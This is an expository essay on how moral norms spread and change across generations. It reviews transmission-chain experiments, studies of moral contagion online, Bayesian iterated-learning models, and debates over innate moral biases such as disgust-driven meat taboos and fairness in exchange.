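Eriksson and Coultas then tested all three phases. Stubbersfield reports that participants were more likely to pick a disgusting legend from a set of headlines, to preserve it when they retold it from memory, and to choose it for sharing. A later study found that Indian participants neither remembered disgusting stories better nor preferred to share them. They preferred to share stories that made them happy or surprised them, while an American sample still favoured disgusting ones. This makes it harder to argue that the taste for disgusting stories is an innate bias.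 People everywhere might be innately quick to notice disgusting things and learn from their own culture whether to repeat them. That could explain the difference in sharing, but not why the Indian participants remembered disgusting stories no better than others. Neither study considered whom the participants imagined they were telling, which may also have differed between the countries.

Disgusting stories don't always involve morality, but two experiments published in 2019 tested moral stories directly. In the first, 40 people, 32 of them women, formed ten transmission chains of four. The first person in each chain read ten very short stories and typed out what they remembered, and the next person read that version. Each story had a moral form, in which someone acted on purpose, and an accidental form with the same outcome. For example, Nigel returns to his bicycle and finds that somebody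 has slashed the tyre in the moral form, or that a thorn has punctured it in the accidental form.

The moral forms survived no better than the accidental ones, but stories that a separate group had rated as more morally good did survive better. Each extra point of rated goodness slightly more than doubled the odds that a person would reproduce a given piece of the story correctly. Ratings of moral badness had no reliable effect.

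The second experiment used eight new stories and 36 people in chains of three, and measured arousal with palm electrodes that detect small changes in sweating. Goodness helped again, raising the odds by nearly half for each point. Arousal did not help; its estimated effect was negative, but the margin of error included zero. The researchers suggested that people favour virtuous stories because telling them makes a good impression and strengthens social bonds.

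These results don't show that a virtuous story will generally outlast a disgusting one. The experimenters varied whether the act in each story was deliberate, and that made no difference to how well the story survived. The advantage for goodness comes from comparing different stories, and there were only ten in one experiment and eight in the other. The advantage also appeared in models that held each story's main emotion constant. In those same models, disgusting stories survived better than stories of gratitude or of being moved by someone's goodness, the feelings that a virtuous act tends to inspire.

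### Moral language online

Studies of social media have far larger samples but much less control. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 messages about three divisive issues. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with 20% more sharing, an effect they called moral contagion.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the finding that moral-emotional words predict more sharing, using the original tweets about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. When they applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, they found the effect in only two. In one of these, on COVID-19, the effect disappeared once they controlled for other features of the messages and their senders, such as the number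 of followers. To show how easily such data yield correlations, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. This count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and was a better predictor than moral-emotional words alone in five.

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis in a preregistered study of 849,266 new observations and found an increase of 15% per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with about 4.8 million observations, and found an average increase of about 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). These results make it unlikely that the original correlation was a fluke of three topics, but more correlations don't by themselves answer the objection about X, Y and Z, which concerned whether the words caused the increase.

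Experiments address that objection more directly. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*, Brady and Van Bavel report five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants. Adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them, so the wording does seem to affect at least what people say they would share.

An average can also hide large differences between topics. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed an issue on individuals. When the issue concerned how institutions govern, the effect weakened or even reversed after the analysis accounted for very active users. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did. If the advantage of moral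 language depends this much on the subject and the speaker, it does not reflect a fixed preference that pushes every moral debate the same way.

### Sharing a story and holding a rule

In the equation for content bias, p is the share of people who hold a norm. Nearly all these experiments instead measure whether people read, remember or repeat a story. A 12% increase in sharing is therefore not a B of 0.12, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

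The stories people pass on reveal little about which norms they adopt, because stories with opposite moral content can carry the same rule. People who hear about a vandal slashing Nigel's tyre and people who hear about a stranger stopping to mend it may both conclude that one shouldn't damage other people's bicycles. If the story about the kind stranger is retold more often, that gives the rule against vandalism no advantage over a rule permitting it, because neither story supports the permissive rule. To learn which norm has the advantage, an experimenter would have to give people comparable evidence for both and see which one they then followed. Evidence about which old etiquette rules survived comes closer to this test because it concerns the rules themselves.

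Sharing can also be a poor sign of approval. Rathje and Van Bavel note in *Psychology of virality* that widely shared content is often not widely liked. People may forward an outrageous opinion to mock it or to warn their friends, and counting shares would make the opinion look successful.

In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) found that people condemned a wrongdoing less after seeing news of it several times, apparently because their emotional reactions had dulled. In another experiment, participants were told that each repeated transgression had drawn over a million negative reactions. Their feelings still dulled, but their condemnation no longer fell. An outrageous act could therefore become famous because it angers people, and then anger them less each time they hear of it. But people can judge an act less severely without changing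 the moral rule they hold. A reader who has grown used to reports of bribery may react mildly to the latest case and still believe, as firmly as before, that officials mustn't take bribes.

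## How small learning biases add up over generations

A slight bias may hardly show in one person's learning. A child who finds one norm a little easier to learn than another will usually still adopt whichever norm her parents follow. But her children will learn from her with the same bias, and so will theirs. Iterated learning is the study of how this repetition changes what people pass on. Most of the mathematics comes from research on why languages have so much in common, but the models are defined only in terms of "hypotheses" and "data", so a hypothesis can be a norm as well as a grammar.

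### One learner

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume that learners follow Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability she gives each possible norm h before seeing any evidence. She then sees some data, d, such as what her teacher does or condemns. For each norm, she multiplies the prior by P(d|h), the probability of seeing those data if the teacher held that norm. Dividing by the total for all norms gives the posterior, the probability she gives each norm after seeing the evidence:

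$$P(h|d) = \frac{P(d|h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d|h')\,P(h')}$$

She picks a norm on the basis of the posterior and acts on it. Her acts are the data for the next learner.

Suppose there are two norms about lost property. Norm A requires people to return what they find, and norm B lets them keep it. Learners have a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and each learner sees her teacher find one thing. The teacher's act misleads her 10% of the time, because people who hold A sometimes give in to temptation and people who hold B sometimes return things to friends. (All these numbers are invented.)

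If the teacher returns the object, the posterior for A is (0.9 × 0.6)/(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.931. If he keeps it, the posterior for A is (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.143.

The learner still has to settle on one norm. Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample from the posterior, which means that a learner whose posterior for A is 0.931 adopts A with probability 0.931. Psychologists often find something like this in experiments. People who think an outcome is 70% likely tend to bet on it about 70% of the time, although betting on it every time would win more often. The model describes the problem that learners face and a solution to it, without assuming that children calculate probabilities. Its results should roughly hold for any learning process that comes close to that solution.

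A teacher who holds A returns the object nine times in ten, so his pupil adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.143, or 0.852. The pupil of a teacher who holds B adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143, or 0.222. In general, the transition probability from norm j to norm i is

$$q_{ij} = \sum_d P(i|d)\,P(d|j)$$

This is the chance that a learner adopts i when her teacher holds j, added up over everything the teacher might do. The transition probabilities form a causal matrix like the one for the village's rules about lying, but here the prior and the error rate determine them.

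### Why the first norm stops mattering

If each learner has one teacher and a share p of one generation holds A, a share 0.852p + 0.222(1 − p) of the next generation will hold it. The table shows the results for two populations, one starting with only B and the other with only A.

| Generation | Share of A, starting from all B | Share of A, starting from all A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 22% | 85% |
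| 2 | 36% | 76% |
| 3 | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 54% | 64% |
| 10 | 59% | 60% |

Both populations settle at 60%, which is the learners' prior for A. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this is no accident of the numbers. Suppose that teachers already hold each norm in proportion to the prior. The data that learners see will then be exactly as common as the learners would expect before seeing any, namely P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h). Each learner samples from her posterior, so the share who end up with norm h is

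$$\sum_d P(h|d)\,P(d) = \sum_d \frac{P(d|h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}\,P(d) = P(h)\sum_d P(d|h) = P(h)$$

The last step works because the probabilities of everything a teacher might do add up to 1. The population therefore stays at the prior once it gets there. In the example, if 60% of teachers hold A, 58% of learners see an object returned and 42% see one kept. Of all learners, 54% see a return and adopt A, and 6% see the object kept but still adopt A, so the total is again 60%.

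A population that starts away from the prior moves towards it because the founders' norm directly influences only the first learners, while the prior influences every learner. This happens only if a line of learners can get from any norm to any other, even if it takes several generations. If people's acts never misled learners about the norm behind them, every child would learn her teacher's norm and the founders' norm would last for ever.

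The 60% can be the share of a large population that has A, if each person learns from one other, or the share of time that a single line of teachers and pupils spends with A. A single line never stops switching between the two, keeping A for an average of about 6.8 generations and B for about 4.5. The 6.8 and 4.5 generations correspond to L and A in the earlier formula for the share of societies that have a norm.

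The prior includes everything that makes a norm easier or harder to learn, such as limits on memory and what the learner already believes about other things, so a culture that comes to match the prior does not necessarily mirror human nature. Griffiths and Kalish warn against reading the prior as a set of innate constraints specific to the subject being learned. They suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner needs before she will adopt a norm. The proof assumes that every generation has the same prior, which may not hold if people get part of it from their culture.

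### How long a departure from the prior lasts

The equation for the next generation can also be written as

p' − 0.6 = λ(p − 0.6),

where λ is 0.852 − 0.222, or 0.63. λ is the share of any departure from the prior that survives a generation. A population that starts with nobody holding A is 60 percentage points below the prior. A generation later it is 38 points below, then 24, then 15.

When learners see more evidence, λ gets closer to 1. In the next table, the prior is still 0.6 and the error rate is still 10%, but each learner sees several independent acts by the same teacher. The last column is based on 25-year generations.

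| Acts each learner sees | λ | Generations to halve a departure | Departure left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.5 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.90 | 6 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 21 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 331 | 92% |

A teacher may well act against his norm once, but he is very unlikely to do so in most of ten acts. A learner who sees more acts therefore identifies her teacher's norm more reliably, and her prior makes a difference less often. The population still ends at 60% A, because more evidence reduces switches from A to B and from B to A in the same proportion.

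In the model, nobody can learn a norm whose prior is zero, which is the strongest of the three readings of the claim that moral change has limits. A norm with a prior of 1% will be rare in the long run, even if everybody held it at the start. But the change can be very slow. If learners see ten acts each and everyone starts with B, fewer than 5% will hold A after a thousand years, although A is the norm they find easier to learn. Historical records that cover a few dozen generations might therefore show a norm holding steady at a frequency far from the one that the learners' bias will eventually produce.

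Real children see far more than ten acts, but the acts are not independent. A father who lies to tax collectors does it every year for the same reason, so twenty of his lies may teach his daughter little more about the rule than one does. Many moral questions also come up rarely. Most people probably never see anyone decide whether to turn in a brother for murder, so the prior could strongly influence their view on that question.

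### Learners who pick the likeliest norm

A learner who wanted the best chance of matching her teacher would always adopt the norm with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling from the posterior. If learners do this, the long-run result need no longer match the prior.

With an error rate of 10%, one act is enough to outweigh the prior. A learner who sees an object returned has a posterior of 93% for A and adopts it, while one who sees it kept has a posterior of 14% for A and adopts B. Pupils then match their teacher 90% of the time, whether the teacher holds A or B, so the prior no longer favours A and the population settles at 50%. Any prior for A between 50% and 90% would give the same result.

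With an error rate of 45%, one act is weak evidence. Even a learner who sees the object kept has a posterior of 0.27/(0.27 + 0.22), or 55%, for A. She adopts A whatever she sees, so everybody holds A after one generation. This happens whenever the error rate is above 40%, which is 1 minus the prior probability of A. If learners instead sampled from the posterior, 60% would end up holding A in both cases.

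The same bias can thus have no long-run effect or fully determine the outcome, depending on how clear the evidence is. Its effect can be enormous when there are many options. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) shows that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals. A conference paper of the same title by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths gives the example of an artificial language with four meanings. Each meaning takes one of four forms, much as English verbs form the past tense in different ways. Of the 256 possible languages, 4 use the same form for every meaning and 24 use a different form for each.

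The learners only slightly prefer regular languages. Before seeing any examples, they give each of the 4 fully regular languages a probability of 0.58%, compared with 0.34% for each of the 24 fully irregular ones. If 5% of examples are misleading, and learners see ten each and always pick the most likely language, the long-run probability of each fully regular language is 14.5%. With three examples each, it is 21%, so the 4 regular languages together rise from about 2% of the prior to about 84% of the long-run distribution.

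A learner who sees three examples has to guess the form of any meaning the examples don't cover. If the regular language is even slightly more probable than the others, every learner who picks the most probable language will guess the regular form. A learner who instead samples languages in proportion to their probability will guess it only slightly more often than the alternatives. Dowman and colleagues point out that the strength of the bias often makes no difference, and that the order in which it ranks the languages matters most.

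A moral code could be similarly regular, for instance if the same rule about lying covered relatives, neighbours, traders and officials. If people learn norms by picking the most likely one, a faint preference for uniform rules could lead nearly every society to adopt them. A norm found almost everywhere therefore need not reflect a strong bias, as in Acerbi and de Courson's model.

If a weak bias leads to nearly the same culture as a strong one, natural selection does little to strengthen it. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) modelled learning, culture and biological evolution together in *Culture shapes the evolution of cognition*, and argue against the view that universal human behaviours need strong, specialised innate constraints. Their argument counts against the strongest forms of moral nativism, but it is compatible with weak biases that have large effects.

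### Chains of real learners

In one experiment, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette had to learn how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. On each trial, a student saw a blue bar, set a red bar to the height she thought went with its width, and then saw a yellow bar of the correct height. After 50 trials, she did 50 more without correction. Her answers in those 50 became the "correct" heights for the next student, though none of the students knew this.

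The students formed 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned one of four relationships between the width of one bar and the height of another, with each relationship used in a quarter of the chains. Height rose with width in a straight line, fell as width increased, followed a U-shape, or was random. Earlier research had found that people learn the rising line most easily.

By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had reached a rising line regardless of what the first student had seen, most of them within a few generations. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled. One of the three chains with a falling line had begun with random pairs, so the falling lines were not just left over from the start.

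This is good evidence that a shared bias can override the starting point, at least when each person learns from a single predecessor in one short session. It is weaker evidence that chains converge to the prior. Students could have produced rising lines in 28 of the 32 chains by sampling from a prior heavily weighted towards such lines, or by having a milder bias and picking the likeliest line.

A task with bars on a screen is also very different from learning moral rules. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) lists function learning, visual memory, reasoning about everyday events, category learning and the evolution of language as topics that researchers have studied with such chains. The list doesn't include moral rules, though it isn't meant to be complete. The chains that passed on stories about slashed tyres and other misdeeds tested how participants recalled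 a story, not how they worked out a rule from examples and applied it to new cases.

An experimenter could test how moral rules change as people pass them on by showing someone a set of verdicts on who deserved blame, asking her to judge new cases by the same standard, and passing her verdicts to the next person. The results would be hard to interpret because adult participants already have moral views. If a chain of American students drifted towards American norms, it would be converging to the students' prior, as the theory predicts, but the result wouldn't show which parts of that prior were innate.

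### Learning from several people

In the proof, each learner has one teacher, but children learn norms from parents, other relatives, neighbours and each other. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) shows that learning from several people can change the outcome completely.

In Smith's model, learners choose between two languages, which can stand in for norms A and B. They give A a prior probability of 0.6, see three acts, and sample from the posterior. Each act comes from a person chosen at random from the previous generation, and the error rate is 5%. If A starts with more than about 45% of the population, it rises to 98%. If it starts with less, B takes over and A settles at about 3%, so neither outcome is close to the prior.

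This happens because learners must choose a single norm from mixed evidence. Suppose a learner sees two acts that fit A and one that fits B. If all three came from people with the same norm, this mix would be 19 times as probable under A as under B. Given her prior, she adopts A about 97% of the time, although only two-thirds of what she saw supported it. Learners therefore follow the majority without wishing to conform.

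The next table gives the long-run share of A for populations that start evenly divided.

| Prior for A | One act | Two acts | Three acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | 99% |

When learners see three acts, a prior of 0.51 leads to almost the same result as a prior of 0.9. The bias helps determine which norm dominates but has little effect on how dominant it becomes. In a larger model with 27 languages, some that learners found fairly easy ended up rarer than the ones they found hardest, so even the final ranking of the languages differed from their ranking in the prior.

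If moral learning works like this, the starting point can permanently decide the outcome, as it did in the earlier models of conformity. The population can stay outside the range that a single-teacher model would predict. But Smith's learners treat mixed evidence as if it all came from one norm, which he accepts is a serious limitation. A child often knows that her grandmother and her schoolteacher disagree about swearing. Smith suggests that the original result might return if learners allowed for such differences.

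### Evidence from the world

Teachers are not the only source of evidence about which norm to adopt. In the original model, what happens in the world is no clue to the right language. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption. If x stands for the events that learners encounter and Q(x) for how often those events occur, the long-run distribution is approximately

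$$\pi(h) = \sum_x P(h|x)\,Q(x)$$

This is the average of what learners would believe after seeing events in the world but before hearing anyone speak. It equals the prior only if learners learn nothing from those events. The result depends on each learner seeing a fairly representative sample of events.

They tested the idea with made-up words for 36 squares that differed in size and in shade, from black to white. In one condition, the sizes fell into two clusters, small and large, with a gap between them. In another, the gap was between dark and light squares, and in a third there was no gap. The first person in each chain learned a random word for every square, and each later person learned the words the previous one produced. After 20 people, the words mainly separated small squares from large ones where there was a gap in size, and dark from light where there was a gap in shade. On a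 scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the words in the size condition scored 0.70 for sorting by size and 0.08 for sorting by shade. Each condition had only two chains, but the two agreed.

The moral equivalent of a gap between sizes would be a feature of life that makes one rule more reasonable than another. For example, meat spoils, which gives hunters a reason to share it. If every generation faces the same conditions, norms can settle far from the learners' prior and stay there.

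### Learners who differ

The proof also requires learners to share a prior and to judge evidence correctly. Navarro and colleagues show what happens when they don't.

The first example of misjudged evidence is a jury taking a straw poll, in which each juror can make out the previous juror's vote from the dents in the notepad. All the jurors saw the same trial and came away 60% confident that the plaintiff should win, so the previous vote adds no information, but they treat it as fresh evidence that is right 90% of the time. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. The jurors sample from their posteriors, as the proof requires, but they exaggerate their own bias by counting the same evidence twice. People may make the same mistake when they treat their neighbours' disapproval of something as independent confirmation of their own, although they all learned it from the same preacher.

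In another simulation, the learners have different priors. Each one sees ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and produces ten for the next learner. Half the learners expect only 9% of sentences to follow the rule, and they hold this expectation as firmly as if they had already seen eleven sentences. The other half expect 67%, but only as firmly as if they had seen three. The average expectation is 38%, but the share of sentences that follow the rule settles at 27%.

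The compromise is lopsided because the flexible learners shift more than the stubborn ones. In the mixed chain, the flexible learners follow the rule 36% of the time, compared with 67% in a chain of their own, while the stubborn learners move only from 9% to 17.5%. If only one learner in four were stubborn, the same arithmetic would put the chain at 42%, still below the average expectation of 52%. A tradition can therefore end up closer to the views of the people who are hardest to persuade than to the average view, even when those people are a minority.

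## Which innate biases in moral learning have been proposed

Iterated learning models work with any prior, so they don't show which norms people actually find easier to learn. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several innate biases that could serve as the prior, and critics have tried to explain the same facts without them.

### How much structure is innate

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, start from a learner with no biases, who picks up whatever norms are around her. They call the view that people learn this way the Pac-Man thesis, after the video-game character that eats everything it meets. Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, compares three models of innate structure, any of which would make the thesis false.

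On the simple innateness model, particular norms are innate. A child would acquire such a norm in almost any environment, even if nobody who raised her held it, so it should appear in every society except in extraordinary circumstances. Universal agreement that murder is wrong doesn't support the model, because "murder" means killing that isn't permitted. When described in neutral terms, rules about who may hurt whom differ a great deal between societies. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid hitting, fighting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America accept violence as a way to settle conflicts and admire displays of bravado. Sripada and Stich conclude that the evidence does not support innate norms. Even the ban on sex within the nuclear family, the best candidate, has had exceptions.

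In the principles-and-parameters model, a form of moral grammar, innate principles fix the general form of moral rules, and a child's experience sets a limited number of switches, or parameters. For example, a principle might forbid harming members of one's group without an excuse, and each culture would settle who belongs to the group and what counts as an excuse. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) argue that the innate moral faculty produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. Carchidi explains that this kind of theory treats the range of possible moral systems as innately limited, but does not claim that the norms themselves are innate. If there were ten two-way switches, a child could learn only 1,024 moral systems.

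The innate biases model makes the weakest claim of the three models, that innate biases only make some norms more likely than others. It predicts that the same themes will recur nearly everywhere, that the rules under each theme will vary, and that most generalisations will have exceptions. Sripada prefers this model because the ethnographic record fits these predictions. Virtually all societies have moral rules about harm, incest, sharing, social justice and the defence of the group, but the rules themselves differ enormously.

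A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two replies to Sripada. John Mikhail points out that the excuses people accept for killing are remarkably similar across cultures and form a short list, including self-defence, necessity, duress, insanity and provocation. This list is more specific than a shared theme and looks more like a fixed set of options. Gilbert Harman complains that Sripada neglects mixed positions. For instance, innate structure might constrain rules about killing tightly and rules about food only loosely, and nothing in the evidence requires one model for all of morality.

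Sripada's argument also works better against nativists who make stronger claims than against people who deny that innate moral biases exist, because unbiased learners who faced similar problems everywhere might produce the same pattern.

Dale defends the innate biases model against Arnon Levy and Yair Levy, who had criticised two more ambitious evolutionary theories. Richard Joyce holds that humans evolved a special capacity for moral judgment, and Sharon Street holds that they evolved tendencies to see certain situations as calling for certain responses. If a neighbour helps a woman mend her roof, Street would say that the woman has an evolved tendency to feel that the favour calls for a return. Dale would say that she merely feels warmly towards the neighbour, and that her culture shapes this feeling into a rule. Dale thinks brain scans fit his view, since different moral judgments involve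 different areas of the brain, as one would expect if the biases evolved separately. He adds that natural selection tends to produce the working design that needs the fewest resources, and a few simple feelings need fewer than a moral faculty.

The argument from simplicity could go further than Dale wants, since it would be simpler still to have no biases for moral learning at all, only the emotions that people needed anyway. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. If a trait is useful in every generation, natural selection may gradually make it innate, because learning it each time is slow and unreliable. General reasoning about evolution therefore doesn't settle how much moral structure is innate.

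Dale also suggests how to test whether a bias towards deferring to elders or authorities is innate. He would doubt that it was if norms of respect were far from universal, or if they were nearly universal and had the same content everywhere. The second condition is hard to accept, because even a weak innate bias leads to nearly uniform results in some models of iterated learning.

### Disgust, anger and meat

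The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposes that emotions bias which norms get passed on. If an act already disgusts people, a rule against it is easier to notice and remember than a rule against something that provokes no emotion. His main evidence is that rules against disgusting conduct in old etiquette manuals were more likely to survive than other rules. Sripada and Stich add that such a bias can act through mistakes in learning. When a child's error turns an emotionally neutral rule into one that fits her emotions, she is likely to keep the new rule and pass it on, while the opposite error tends to disappear.

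Disgust can affect moral judgment directly. In an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, hypnotised participants learned to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". They then condemned wrongdoing in short stories more harshly when the stories contained the word, and a significant number even found something questionable in stories where nobody had done anything wrong.

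This is weak evidence for a bias in learning, because the experiment measured verdicts on single cases and didn't involve learning a norm. The effect may also be much smaller than it first seemed. In a 2015 meta-analysis of studies on disgust unrelated to the act being judged, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found only a slight average effect on moral judgment, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

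Anger matters more for enforcement. In a large cross-cultural survey that Sripada and Stich describe, people rated unfairness and immorality as the strongest causes of anger. People will also pay to punish others. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, participants invested in a common fund over six rounds, with anonymous partners who changed every round. Punishing a partner cost money and could bring the punisher no later benefit, but 84.3% of participants did it at least once, and 34.3% did it five times or more.

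Anger mostly depends on the norms people already hold. A Yanomamö man and a Semai man would probably be angry at different things, and each man's anger would support his own community's rules. Anger is a content bias only if some acts provoke it more readily than others before any norm forbids them. Being attacked or cheated may be such an act. The case for disgust is easier to make, because rot, faeces and sickness seem to disgust people largely regardless of local rules.

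The taboo on meat is the most developed example. Daniel Fessler and Carlos David Navarrete, in *Meat Is Good to Taboo* (2003), compared food taboos in 78 cultures and found that meat is the main target, even though people prize it. They argue that meat carries more dangerous germs than plants do, so people who easily came to feel disgust at it would have had an advantage.

Fessler and Navarrete suggest three steps from disgust to taboo. A person who falls ill after a meal develops an aversion to what she ate, and others can acquire the aversion by watching her. People who find a food revolting also tend to recoil when someone else eats it, as if they were eating it themselves. Finally, once most of the group avoids the food, people start to see avoiding it as the right thing to do. The bias makes meat a likely target, but whether a society bans pork, dog or horse depends on accidents of illness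 and history.

Dale considers the objection that people might ban meat simply because rotten meat is disgusting, without any special bias. He replies that all rotten food is disgusting, so this wouldn't explain why taboos fall on meat so much more than on vegetables. His reply weakens that objection, but other explanations also single out meat. The National Humanities Center's *One Man's Meat* (2011) proposes that humans feel guilt because they sympathise with suffering animals, and that banning some kinds of meat dilutes or displaces a person's responsibility for killing and eating animals in general.

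Disgust at possible infection and guilt about killing should both lead to more taboos on animals than on plants, so the survey of 78 cultures can't show which explanation is right. Taboos on milk might, because milk spoils quickly and can carry disease but can be obtained without killing an animal. If disgust drives the taboos, milk should attract more of them than equally nourishing plant foods do. Guilt about killing gives no reason to expect this difference.

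Disgust can also result from the norm. *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (Fessler, 2003) found, in a survey of 945 adults, that people who were more easily disgusted ate more meat. People who avoided meat for moral reasons were no more easily disgusted than people who avoided it for other reasons. The researchers concluded that moral vegetarians come to find meat disgusting because they think it wrong to eat. This doesn't refute the account of traditional taboos, which people mostly learn in childhood and don't choose, but it does mean that a community's disgust at a forbidden meat is poor evidence of where the taboo came from.

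### Fair exchange

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber (2013) proposed a bias toward sharing the gains from working together in proportion to each person's contribution. They argue that, over many generations, competition for partners favoured people with a genuine sense of fairness. If two equally useful people produce ten units of food together and one insists on keeping seven, the other would do better with anyone who offers four. A person who always gives away more than partners could get elsewhere keeps her partners but ends up poorer. A sense of fairness would favour norms of returning help, rewarding effort and making a penalty fit the harm done.

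Baumard and his colleagues draw some of their evidence from economic games, in which people who divide money they have earned often take account of who earned how much. They also draw on experiments by Baumard and other colleagues, in which children of three and four could give more to whoever had contributed more to a joint task, though they often preferred an equal split when one was possible.

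But competition for partners also happens within a single lifetime. A child who keeps all the best toys soon plays alone, and she can learn from this to share without an innate bias about fairness. Culture also matters early, since children in different societies already have different fairness norms by the age of nine.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby looked for a more specific mechanism, one that detects cheats. They used a reasoning task in which people look for cases that would break a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Most people correctly check whether Q is true when they know that P is, but usually fewer than a third check whether P is true when they know that Q is false. That proportion rises to around 75% when breaking the rule would mean taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. For example, when a rule required anyone who borrowed a car to fill the tank, 76% of participants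 checked whether someone who had not filled the tank had borrowed the car. The improvement also appeared with unfamiliar rules, such as one requiring men who eat cassava root to have a facial tattoo.

If people are unusually good at spotting cheats, norms about exchange will be easier to enforce than many others, and perhaps easier to keep. The results don't show that the skill is innate, because adults have had years of practice with bargains. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also suspects that motivation explains part of the effect, and doubts that people would still do so badly on the other rules if a million dollars depended on it.

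*The Evolution of Moral Cognition* argues on theoretical grounds that evolution must have supplied specialised programs for particular social problems, because a general-purpose mind could not work out which of its options would leave the most descendants in the distant future. The point about descendants seems right, but a general-purpose learner wouldn't need to make that calculation. It could repeat whatever had brought food, company or praise, since these have coincided with reproductive success often enough for this to work.

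Even a well-supported bias towards fair exchange would cover only part of morality. Stich (2008) notes in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality* that rules about food, sex, deference and disposing of the dead are as widespread as rules about reciprocity, and he sees no good reason to treat cooperation as more central.

### Prepared intuitions

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph (2004) proposed a broader set of biases, arguing that people have innately prepared intuitions about suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. They later added loyalty to one's group. These intuitions are flashes of approval or disapproval at certain kinds of events, such as a child in pain or a subordinate's insolence. Cultures build different virtues on the same intuitions. One culture may turn the intuition about purity into strict rules for meals and washing, while another hardly uses it.

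The term "prepared" comes from research on fear. In a 1989 study, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed monkeys edited videos of other monkeys that seemed to be afraid of a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. The viewers learned to fear the snake and the crocodile but not the flowers or the rabbit. They had been raised in a laboratory, so they had no chance to learn about snakes in the wild, and the frightened behaviour was the same in each video. The monkeys learned to fear snakes more easily than flowers, though they weren't born with a full-blown fear of snakes.

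Haidt and Joseph drew up their list of moral themes mainly by comparing earlier lists and looking for what these had in common, rather than from an experiment. Many of the earlier lists resemble theirs. Richard Shweder and his colleagues sort moral systems into ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, which Paul Rozin's group links to anger, contempt and disgust respectively. Sripada and Stich find such proposals intriguing, but they can't tell whether the proposed innate structures are supposed to limit which norms people can learn. Since the themes were drawn from existing moralities, finding them there also doesn't confirm a prediction. The distinctive prediction is that children should need less evidence to learn a rule about purity than an equally simple rule that no innate intuition supports.

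### Learning without moral biases

Some features of moral rules that look innate might come from ordinary inference. Most people think it is wrong to cause certain harms, but don't think they are obliged to prevent the same harms whenever they can. Parents rarely explain this distinction, and defenders of moral grammar regard such untaught knowledge as a sign of innate structure. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols and colleagues (2016) argue that children can infer the distinction from the examples they see.

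Suppose a child is working out which of two rules applies in a shared courtyard. The narrow rule forbids people to drop litter, while the broad one forbids them to allow litter there, which also covers walking past litter that someone else has dropped. If the broad rule forbids three times as many kinds of conduct (an invented figure), and each kind is equally likely to come up as an example, then only a third of the scoldings the child sees under that rule would be for dropping litter. Under the narrow rule, all of them would be. Each scolding for dropping litter therefore triples the odds of the narrow rule relative to the broad one, and n of them multiply those odds by 3ⁿ.

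Even a child who began by thinking the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one would favor the narrow rule after three such scoldings, with odds of 27 to 10, or a probability of 73%. After five, the probability would be 96%. She would learn a rule about acts because nobody got into trouble for leaving other people's litter on the ground.

Nichols and colleagues found that nearly all the prohibitions in recorded speech to young children concern what the child herself does. They also taught adults new rules by example. Participants who saw only examples of people doing something forbidden tended to infer a rule about acts. Those who also saw people get in trouble for leaving a situation as it was tended to infer a broader rule that covers both. This makes it unlikely that adults, at least, have a strong innate preference for rules about acts.

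The argument concerns the form of rules more than their content, so it doesn't explain why many societies have taboos on meat and few have taboos on vegetables. It also depends on adults already scolding children mainly for what they do, so it explains how rules about acts survive better than it explains how they arose.

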